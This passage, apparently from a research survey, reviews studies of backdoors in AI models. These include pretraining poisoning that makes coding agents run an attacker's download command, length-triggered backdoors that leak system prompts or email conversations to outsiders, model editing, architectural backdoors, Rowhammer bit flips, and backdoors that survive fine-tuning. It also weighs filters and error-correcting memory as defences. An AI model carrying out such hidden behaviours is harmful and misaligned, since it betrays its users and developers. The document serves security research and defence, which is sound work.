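Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. After Pythia had learned to switch to German almost every time, the team trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly. How slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but three cases were too few to reveal a pattern. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned data came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the success rate close to zero.

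More targeted training worked faster. The team treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and longer training brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, the team knew which behaviour to correct. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a developer's full safety training.

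### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did put poisoned models through the later stages of training, and they chose a more dangerous behaviour. Their models were agents that wrote terminal commands, which other software carried out. The backdoor made them write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The model only has to memorise this one command, and the attacker can change the script at any time.

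The team trained three models from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It trained each one on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. The team then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, first fine-tuning them on good answers and terminal commands, then training them to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones, and finally rewarding them for completing terminal tasks that software could check.

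The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, an odd run of characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary string that occurs naturally, in this case a particular company's name in a file path, which employees of that company might type in a normal request.

Hu and colleagues tested each agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 requests containing the trigger. Their main measure counts a request as a success for the attacker if the malicious command appears in at least one of the 32 attempts. They argue that this suits a deployed agent because it may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This measure also gives much higher figures than the share of single attempts that succeed. The table shows both measures at the end of training, averaged over three runs, for the more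 effective of two ways of writing the poison.

| Model size | Ordinary string, at least 1 of 32 | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With the rare string, 10.5% of requests succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of requests would have succeeded at least once. The successes must therefore have clustered in certain requests, and repeating most of the others would not have helped the attacker. Results also varied a lot between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string.

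Models trained without poison never wrote the malicious command. The poisoned agents wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on terminal tasks without a trigger. They also did as well as clean models on standard tests of ability, so a developer who ran only those tests would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The two triggers are hard to compare fairly because they came with different requests. The rare string appeared in text attached to unrelated tasks, such as checking when a file last changed. The company's name appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is more natural. The reported controls do not include setup requests with a different company's name in the path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the name itself.

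### Why stated rules outlasted imitated dialogues

The figures in the table come from documents that stated a rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note mentioning that a certain kind of path calls for the attacker's command. The team also tried imitation dialogues, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. These were far less effective, even though they resemble the agent's eventual work much more closely. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary string succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 3.2% of requests, and the rare string on 0.0%.

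Hu and colleagues suggest that a dialogue teaches the model a way of responding, which later training on clean dialogues overwrites, while a stated rule is more like a fact about the world. Later training teaches the agent how to use a terminal but does not contradict the rule, so the agent can still act on it. The dialogues also depended on a chat template. An outsider does not know which template the developer will choose, so the team wrote the dialogues in 32 public templates, none of which the finished agents used.

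The results fit this explanation. Just after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command at least once for 30.2% of ordinary-string requests. That rose to 92.0% after the first clean stage, which taught it to hold a conversation, and barely changed afterward. The success rate was also nearly the same for paths that had appeared in the poisoned data and paths that had not, so the model had learned a general pattern. But Hu and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, and some of the prose documents' advantage may have come from their greater variety, since they were written in 50 styles and the dialogues in 20.

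### How far the two studies agree

Hu and colleagues' main experiment poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens. That is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor. They also tried smaller amounts. With 0.0005% poisoned, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests to the 4-billion-parameter model. The success rate for a single attempt was 0.07%, and the team did only one run.

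The attack never worked with 250 documents. The team tested this number with both triggers on the two smaller models and with the ordinary string on the largest, where 250 documents made up 0.00005% of the data. So 250 documents is not a general threshold for poisoning a language model. The documents in this study were much shorter than those Souly and colleagues used, at roughly 200 tokens each. The behaviour was also more complicated and had to survive three further stages of training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining.

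Neither team trained a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues found that attacks worked better on larger models and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found the opposite trend for another kind of poison in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They planted short exchanges that praised one company over a competitor, with no trigger, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At 0.1% poison, every model became about 19 to 21 percentage points more likely to favour the chosen company. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of this shift and the largest kept 2.6. It is not known which trend would hold for a model a hundred times larger.

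In both backdoor studies, the researchers also skipped the hardest part of a real attack by putting the poison straight into the training data. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty was always getting any text into the data, more than supplying enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

There is some evidence that people are trying to poison training data. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a network of pro-Kremlin websites has published millions of pieces of propaganda, almost certainly to shape language models' answers. DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, found some of this material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. The propaganda is meant to influence opinions openly, and its presence in the archive does not prove that it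 changed any model.

### Filtering out the poison

The most direct countermeasure is to remove poisoned text before training. Developers already filter out most of the text they collect, for reasons unrelated to security. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poisoned text would survive this filtering if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming real sites, they took saved pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the public filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

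| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment remains after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes checks that it is in English | 40.4% |
| The page passes an automatic judgement of quality | 47.1% |

Multiplying these shares gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But their comparison with the 250-document result favors the attacker. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents. The team also assumed that sites would accept the comments, but some sites have protections against automated posting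 that don't appear in a saved page.

The filters removed pages with planted comments about as often as pages with their original comments. Among pages whose comments survived text extraction, 5.5% of those with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of those with original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. They also had a language model revise the planted comments repeatedly using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Advertisements were not a viable way to plant poison, because their content almost never appears in the text that crawlers save.

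Rewriting had a clearer effect. Some developers use a language model to paraphrase web text before training to improve its style. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, random characters like those used in gibberish attacks survived in only 1.2% of documents. In examples meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content survived in 70%. False claims in fluent prose survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore probably ruin most gibberish backdoors, but it is much less effective against plain assertions. Hu and colleagues' stated rules are also in plain prose, but they depend on an exact command that a paraphrase might damage, a possibility the researchers did not test.

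If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the attacker can get past an imperfect filter by submitting more of them. To get 250 through, the attacker can submit 2,500 if the filter catches 90%, or 25,000 if it catches 99%. The filter makes the attack harder, but it has to be nearly perfect to rule it out. However, a developer who already discards most web pages can tolerate many false alarms. Anthropic also points out that the attacker has to commit to the poison first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the trained model.

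Such filters are largely untested on pretraining data. One earlier method removes words strongly associated with a particular label, but *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that it works only for text classification, where every example has a label. Graf and colleagues propose stripping out comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to find newly added text. They did not measure how much poison these steps would remove or how much useful text a developer would lose.

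## Experiments on changing weights, model code and memory directly

Even a perfect filter on training data would not stop an attacker from changing a model after training. The attacker can rewrite some of the stored weights, alter the program that does the model's calculations, or disturb the memory chips that hold the weights while the model runs.

### Editing a single fact

Researchers developed model editing so that developers could correct an outdated fact without retraining the whole model. One method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), picks a weight matrix *W* that helps the model recall facts about a subject. It replaces *W* with *W* + *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are single columns of numbers. This is the smallest possible LoRA adapter, added permanently to the weights. When an internal signal *x* reaches the edited matrix, the output is

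*Wx* + *u*(*v*·*x*).

ROME sets *u* to push the output towards the new answer. It sets *v* so that *v*·*x* is large when *x* represents the chosen subject and close to zero otherwise, so most of the model's other answers stay the same.

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to plant a false fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but did not disclose the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after the pair made the experiment public.

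The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because ToxiGen does not test knowledge of history. Huynh and Hardouin also had a commercial interest, since their company was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from.

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) tested edited models more broadly than earlier work. It found that edits could plant both popular falsehoods and obscure technical ones with little effect on general knowledge and reasoning. Popular falsehoods were easier to plant. But editing in a single biased sentence also made a model's other answers more biased, so an edit can have effects beyond its subject. The study did not test larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and left them for later work.

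Editing can also create a backdoor if the altered weights respond to a trigger instead of a subject. *BadEdit* (2024) did this in models with billions of parameters using 15 poisoned examples, and reported that answers to clean inputs did not change. *MEGen* (2024) also plants a backdoor by editing, and notes that adding parameters leaves more visible traces than changing existing ones.

The attacker needs white-box access to a copy of the model and a way to get other people to use the edited version. A file hash, or checksum, would reveal the edit only to someone who compared it with the original model's hash rather than one copied from the look-alike page. Ordinary capability tests would miss the change unless they happened to cover the edited fact or include the trigger.

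### Backdoors in the architecture

Retraining a model's weights from scratch erases anything an attacker hid in them. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues instead hid a backdoor in the code that arranges the layers, so that it survives retraining. This code runs on every input, whereas a malicious loading script runs when someone opens the file.

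The team worked with image classifiers, in which an image normally passes through the layers in order. They added a connection that carries the original image straight to a layer near the end. Fixed arithmetic along this connection detects black and white pixels that are close together. It calculates one number that is large near white pixels and another that is large near black ones, then multiplies them. The product is close to zero unless both colours occur within the same few pixels. When they do, the connection adds numbers large enough to outweigh the values from the rest of the network.

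This check contains no weights, so retraining cannot change it. Training could still teach the later layers to cancel its effect, but only if the check often fired on training images, as the team saw with some less selective designs. A check that almost never fires on ordinary images causes no errors for training to correct.

The table compares this backdoor with two that change only the weights. The accuracy figures come from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing scores 10%. The team trained each attack 50 times and kept the best result.

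| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Poisoned training data | 81.2% | 10.1% | Faded slowly | Gone |
| Weights altered by hand | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Altered architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Remained | Remained |

For the fine-tuning test, the team trained classifiers of German traffic signs further on Belgian signs. For the retraining test, they discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture on photographs of faces. The trigger still cut the retrained model's accuracy to about an eighth.

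This attack makes the model fail, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer it gives because they cannot know the victim's final weights. The signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues designed is also an architectural backdoor.

A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), reports that backdoors in a network's individual operations have also survived full retraining. It mentions attacks through compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a particular chip. In such an attack, the published code and weights could both be clean. The survey found no mainstream benchmark that measures whether a repair has fully removed an architectural backdoor.

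The attacker has to get the victim to use their code, for example by publishing a convenient open-source version of a popular architecture. Hashing the weights would not help, since the victim may have trained them honestly. Hashing the code would reveal a change to a trusted release, but not a backdoor that was there from the start. Capability tests would probably miss the backdoor, because accuracy on normal images fell by only about one percentage point. Someone reading the code might notice the unusual connection from the input to a late layer, although architectures designed by automated search can be very hard to read.

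### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker who cannot change any file may still be able to change a model's weights in memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip restores it every 64 milliseconds or less. The cells sit in rows, and reading any cell opens its whole row. Opening a row repeatedly makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, and if a cell loses enough charge before the chip restores it, its bit flips. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker repeatedly reads only their own memory to flip bits in a neighbouring row, which may hold someone else's model.

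The harm depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a whole number *e*, and ten fraction bits that form a whole number *m*. Apart from some special cases, its value is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + *m*/1,024).

A weight of 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, so *e* is 14 and the value is 2⁻¹. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, so *e* becomes 30 and the value becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping most of the other bits changes the value far less.

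| Bit that flips in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.5005 |

Most trained weights are between −2 and 2, and every weight in that range has a 0 as its top exponent bit. An attacker who wants to do the most damage therefore needs that bit to be stored in a memory cell that can be flipped from 0 to 1.

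In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The memory's built-in defence watches for rows that open too often and refreshes their neighbours. It appeared to track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of the memory chip), so the team got around it by hammering more rows. They hammered four banks for about 30 hours each and found a total of eight bits that would flip. They found none on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory.

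In the attack on AI models, attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, with error correction switched off. The attacker reserved a stretch of memory containing a vulnerable bit, then released it so the victim's software would store weights there. The team tried four of the vulnerable bits on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. They made 50 attempts with each, shifting the model in memory so that the bit landed on a different weight every time, and reported the worst result.

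Two of the four bits lined up with the top exponent bit. They reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08% in one case and 0.02% in the other. With one of these bits, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The other two bits lined up with the fraction, and no model lost as much as 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. With 32-bit weights, none of the vulnerable bits lined up with the top exponent bit, so the damage was limited.

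### Backdoors from flipped bits

The same fault can be used more subtly to plant a backdoor, because a model that gets almost everything wrong will not stay in service for long. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) were the first to plant one on real hardware, in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*. Their attack needed several bit flips in different places, which is difficult because vulnerable memory cells are scattered unpredictably.

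Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of bit flips to one with an attack called OneFlip, described in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*. They looked for a weight in the classifier's last layer that a single flip would change only moderately, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. The weight connects one internal feature of the image to one possible answer, and they designed a faint image pattern that makes this feature very strong. In their illustration, the pattern raises the feature from 0.1 to 10, so the altered weight adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the score of the attacker's chosen answer. Ordinary images rarely produce such a strong feature, so the model classifies them much as before.

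Across four image datasets, OneFlip's attack success rate averaged 99.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.06%. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 14% of the time with the pattern alone and 10% of the time, no better than chance, with the bit flip alone. The team reproduced the bit flips on two desktop computers with older (DDR3) and newer (DDR4) memory. OneFlip's target models stored weights as 32-bit numbers, but *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-bit attack on quantised models, which store weights in fewer bits.

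In practice, hammering rarely flips just the intended bit. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules and counted every bit that flipped. With a small classifier, OneFlip worked well on the module with the fewest vulnerable cells, but on the module with the most, its success rate was 66.7% and accuracy on clean images dropped to 64.2%. The comparison may put OneFlip at a disadvantage, since the team gave every method a trigger of the same size and position.

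ROBBIN maps the vulnerable cells in a module, then places parts of the model so that all the flips together produce the backdoor. It achieved a success rate of about 90% on all three modules, but the smaller classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by about five percentage points. The flips account for only part of this success. On one module, the trigger alone misled the unaltered small classifier 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. Adding the flips raised these figures to 95% and 90%.

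Bit flips can affect language models too. *PrisonBreak* (2024) used targeted flips on an A6000 to remove a model's safeguards until someone reloaded it.

All these attackers must run programs on the machine that holds the model. To plant a backdoor, they also need white-box access to the model and enough time to map the memory. Hashing the model file doesn't detect the change, because the file on disk stays the same. Li and colleagues note that a flip at the end of training could become permanent, because the developer would save it with the model and any hash made afterwards would match. Capability tests on the running copy would expose the damage from GPUHammer at once and might pick up ROBBIN's five-point drop, but would almost certainly miss OneFlip. Testers who load a fresh copy from disk will be testing a clean model, as Roy and colleagues point out.

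### Error-correcting memory and other defences

Nvidia's main recommendation against Rowhammer is error-correcting code (ECC) memory. On the A6000, ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct one flipped bit in those 16 bytes, or to detect two but not correct them. It would have corrected all eight bit flips in GPUHammer. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine learning programs by 3–10%. It also takes up about 6% of the memory, and many systems leave it off by default.

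Attacks have since become much stronger. GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, three attacks that researchers announced in 2026, flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. An attacker who corrupts these tables can read and write other programs' data. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, the GPUBreach attack can also lead to control of the whole computer. Error-correcting memory (ECC) would have stopped all three attacks.

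*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by the GPUHammer researchers and a fourth colleague, describes a way past the built-in defence. The attack hammers the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows that divert the defence. With ECC off, it flipped 57,247 bits in four banks of an A6000, compared with 22 using the GPUHammer method. The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times more flips compares the new attack on an A5000 with the old one on an A6000. With both attacks on the A5000, the increase was about 143 times.

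With ECC on, the A6000 still had 94 errors that it detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. In that one, three bits had flipped within the same 16 bytes. The ECC handled this as a single-bit error, so its "correction" changed a fourth bit. Each of the 94 detected errors made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. By causing roughly one such error an hour, an attacker could keep the machine out of service more than a fifth of the time.

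Crashing the GPU did not fully protect the data, because programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds after a detected error and could use the corrupted values. After about four days of preparation, the team used this delay to take control of the host computer, though they did not tamper with a model. An attacker with that much control could presumably rewrite any weights on the machine. A backdoor made only from flips that get past ECC would be much harder, because so few flips do. The attack caused no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards the team tried, or on cards with HBM, the memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100.

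Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Cloud companies can also divide a GPU so that different customers never share a memory bank, which would block the GPUHammer attack on another customer's model.

Another option is to keep weights out of vulnerable memory. When Roy and colleagues did this on one module, accuracy recovered to 91% and the attack did no better than the trigger alone. But this made 36.7% of that module's memory unavailable for model weights. On the other two modules, the shares would be 7.1% and 60.9%.

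Software can also check the weights repeatedly while the model runs, for example by recalculating a checksum. This would catch a changed weight if done often enough, but not a change to the program that uses the weights. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues flipped a single bit in that program and evaded every known defence, mostly because those defences examined only the model.

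## Experiments on backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Someone who tampers with a base model usually can't control what happens to it next. The bank in the earlier example fine-tunes its copy on old loan applications, which changes the weights and might erase a backdoor by accident. In experiments, some backdoors fade during fine-tuning and others survive almost intact. A few do nothing until the user fine-tunes the model.

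### Early evidence from traffic signs and faces

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned the training data of a classifier for American traffic signs so that it misread any sign with a small sticker on it. In one version, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3% when the sticker was present. They then adapted the classifier to Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. They kept the convolutional layers, which turn a picture into features such as edges and shapes, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures.

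The Swedish classifier correctly identified 74.9% of ordinary signs and 61.6% of signs with the sticker. A Swedish classifier made from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker alone explains only a small part of the drop. The backdoor survived but was far weaker than before, and it made errors more common without causing any particular wrong answer.

Gu and colleagues found groups of units in the last convolutional layer that responded only to the sticker, and these still responded in the Swedish classifier. Multiplying those units' input weights by 20 before release cut the Swedish classifier's accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%, which a user might notice.

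*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) showed how an attacker could choose the wrong answer, even one that the base model cannot give. Suppose the attacker wants some future face-recognition system to mistake strangers for a certain politician. The attacker collects a few photographs of the politician and records the features that one of the base model's internal layers computes from them. The attacker then trains the model further so that any face with the trigger produces nearly the same features at that layer, and finally restores the original output layer, which has no label for the politician.

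The backdoor has no effect until a user adds the politician to the list of people to recognise. If the user trains only the later layers, those layers receive almost identical features for the politician and for a stranger with the trigger, so they cannot learn to recognise the politician without also accepting the stranger.

The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time for handwritten digits and 100% of the time for traffic signs, faces and irises. With pictures of politicians from the web, it succeeded 99.8% of the time for one target and 60% when the team planted nine targets in the same model. The backdoor sometimes lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. One face classifier scored 91.8% on them, compared with 97.4% for one made from a clean base model.

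These latent backdoors work only if the user leaves the altered layers unchanged. In a face model with 16 layers and a backdoor at the 14th, the attack's success rate dropped to zero if the user also trained any earlier layer. But training more layers needs more data, and people often reuse a model because they have little data. In the team's tests, accuracy fell as they trained more layers on the same small dataset. The attacker can also publish the model with recommendations on which layers to freeze, as honest publishers do.

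### Language models in which every weight can change

Users of language models often train all the weights during fine-tuning, so an attacker cannot count on any layer staying unchanged. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied this case with BERT, an early language model from Google. Their triggers were rare strings of letters that made a fine-tuned classifier label a negative review as positive, a toxic post as harmless or a spam message as genuine.

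Let *L*ₚ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works well, and *L*_FT the loss on the user's own task. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

−η (∇*L*ₚ · ∇*L*_FT).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the user's training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the training weakens it. If they are at right angles, a small training step has almost no effect on it. The attack adds a penalty whenever the product is negative, which pushes the poisoned model towards weights where the user's training will not weaken the backdoor. An attacker without the user's data estimates the second gradient from a similar public dataset.

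Rare triggers also help the attacker because fine-tuning barely changes their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary. An embedding receives almost no gradient if its token hardly ever appears in the fine-tuning data. Kurita and colleagues therefore replaced the embeddings of their triggers with the average embedding of ten words associated with the answer they wanted.

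They tested the sentiment attack on a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, after three passes of clean fine-tuning. When the attacker had the same dataset as the user, the trigger made the model label every negative review as positive, with or without these precautions. When the attacker had only Yelp or Amazon reviews, plain poisoning still succeeded every time. With only IMDb film reviews, it succeeded 14.5% of the time, while the version with the gradient penalty reached 99.8%.

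This pattern is strange because IMDb was the closest match in subject. The classifier from the failed attack also did unusually poorly on ordinary reviews, with 83.1% accuracy against 92.9% for a clean one. The poisoning may have damaged the base model more generally, so that fine-tuning had to change it more.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

A backdoor in the weights causes no errors for fine-tuning to correct if the trigger is absent from the user's examples. In this way it resembles the architectural backdoor that almost never fired on ordinary images.

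A single ReLU unit shows this exactly. For an input *x*, the unit computes

*h* = max(0, *v*·*x* + *b*)

and passes *h*, multiplied by an output weight *u*, to the next layer. Suppose that *v*·*x* + *b* is positive when the trigger is present and well below zero for every ordinary input. On ordinary inputs *h* is then zero, and a slight change to *v*, *b* or *u* makes no difference to anything the model does. All three gradients are zero, so gradient descent leaves the unit as it was, however many clean examples the user has.

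Real backdoors usually share weights with ordinary behaviour, so training that improves the ordinary behaviour can disturb the backdoor by chance. How much it is disturbed depends on how far the shared weights move. Users normally fine-tune briefly and at a low learning rate to keep what the base model has learned, so most weights do not move far.

Fine-tuning also changes a model's weights unevenly. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes an attack that places the backdoor in a language model's first layers, because fine-tuning tends to erase backdoors in the higher layers.

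The argument fails when clean data contains the trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary word, users' examples will show the model the correct response to it. Training designed to correct bad behaviour is also different from ordinary fine-tuning. Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments tested how well this corrective training removes a backdoor.

### Placing a backdoor where little changes

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, measured which parts of a model change least during fine-tuning and put a backdoor only in those parts. Their attack, INFUSE, targets vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

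The team first fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks. For each component, they measured how far the weights moved, how much this affected the model's errors, and how much the component's internal signals changed. The parts that process images and language moved 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce the robot's movements and read its joint positions. The team then froze the parts that move a lot and trained the others on demonstrations in which the robot misbehaves whenever a certain everyday object is in view.

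After clean fine-tuning on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, INFUSE had an average attack success rate of 95.3% in a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA, an earlier attack on the same kind of model. On a second model the figures were 85.9% and 45.2%, and on a third, with a different simulator, 91.7% and 39.4%. BadVLA was designed for attackers who can influence the user's fine-tuning, which this test did not allow.

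The best evidence that a backdoor's location affects its survival comes from training it into different parts of the model. When Zhou and colleagues trained it into the whole model, its success rate after fine-tuning was 42.2%, compared with 10.8% when they put it only in the parts that change most. The comparison does not show how strong each backdoor was before fine-tuning, so some of the gap could have existed from the start. The team also chose the stable parts by fine-tuning on the same groups of LIBERO tasks that they later used for testing, which a real attacker might not be able to do. The result on the third model suggests that an attacker may not need the same tasks, because the user's data there came from another source.

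These success rates also mean something different from the usual share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor behaviour. The team compared how often the robot completed its task with and without the trigger, and scaled the result by the performance of a clean model:

(1 − *T*/*T*₀) × *N*/*N*₀, with a maximum of 1.

*T* and *N* are the rates at which the backdoored model completes the task with and without the trigger, and *T*₀ and *N*₀ are the same rates for the clean model.

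| Task | Clean model, no trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 46% | 44% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 23% | 6% | 71.9% |
| Put an object in a box | 18% | 18% | 2% | 88.9% |

The average attack success rate was 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for BadVLA. But the clean robot completed only 29.3% of its tasks on average. The highest figure in the table, for the box task, reflects a fall in the robot's successes from 18 in 100 to 2. Any failure by the robot also counts as a successful attack, so the rate shows that the robot stopped doing its job, not that it made a movement the attacker chose.

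### A trigger that ordinary data can contain

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so the text itself need not contain anything suspicious. A language model must track the position of each token to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so it can learn to behave differently once the text passes a certain length. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91.4% in a test on news classification.

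To test what the model was responding to, the team kept short inputs the same but changed the tokens' position numbers. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect, but tripling the spacing between positions set off the backdoor every time, so the model was responding to the distance between tokens.

In one version, a long enough message made the model reveal its system prompt, including prompts it had never seen in training. In another, the model was meant to send the user's conversation to an outsider through an email tool. It produced a correct email request in 75% of 32 trials with conversations longer than 700 tokens, and in 1% of 100 trials with conversations shorter than 500. Nobody had to type a trigger phrase, because a conversation could trigger the backdoor once it was long enough. Whether the email would be sent depends on the software around the model.

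The team planted the prompt-leaking backdoor using a dataset of programming questions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%, which is still enough for an attacker who can send many messages. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so it would not alert the user to the backdoor.

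This loss is still much larger than INFUSE's. Part of the reason may be that news articles differ in length. Any article long enough to count as a trigger would have an ordinary topic label, so the training could teach the model to ignore the trigger. A related experiment by Wen and colleagues partly supports this. They mixed correctly labelled examples of the trigger length into the poisoned data itself. When they raised the number of these examples from 20 to 100, a backdoor that required one exact length dropped from 96.9% to 78.1%, while one that responded to any length above a threshold dropped only from 98.0% to 94.9%.

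### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

The latent backdoors of 2019 became active when a user added a particular label. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make fine-tuning itself activate the backdoor, whatever data the user chose. They used CLIP, a model that links images with written descriptions and that many people adapt to classify pictures.

The attacker prepares the base model by repeatedly simulating a user:

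1. A temporary copy of the model goes through a few steps of ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large public collection of pictures.
2. One measurement checks that the trained copy gives the attacker's answer when a picture carries the trigger, and correct answers otherwise.
3. Another checks that the model before this training gives nearly the same outputs as a clean model.
4. The attacker adjusts the original weights and the trigger to improve both measurements.

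The final trigger is a pattern too faint to see. The optimisation finds weights at which the backdoor is inactive, but a small change in a direction that fine-tuning is likely to take would activate it.

For the main test, the team prepared the model using only ImageNet, then fine-tuned it with LoRA adapters on five other image datasets, with 16 labelled pictures per class. The table gives attack success rates before and after fine-tuning for the team's method and two older ones. BadCLIP is an attack designed for CLIP.

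| User's dataset | Plain poisoning, before → after | BadCLIP, before → after | Dormant Backdoor, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.2% → 4.5% | 98.5% → 98.1% | 0.1% → 99.2% |
| Flowers102 | 99.5% → 20.6% | 100.0% → 85.3% | 0.1% → 99.2% |
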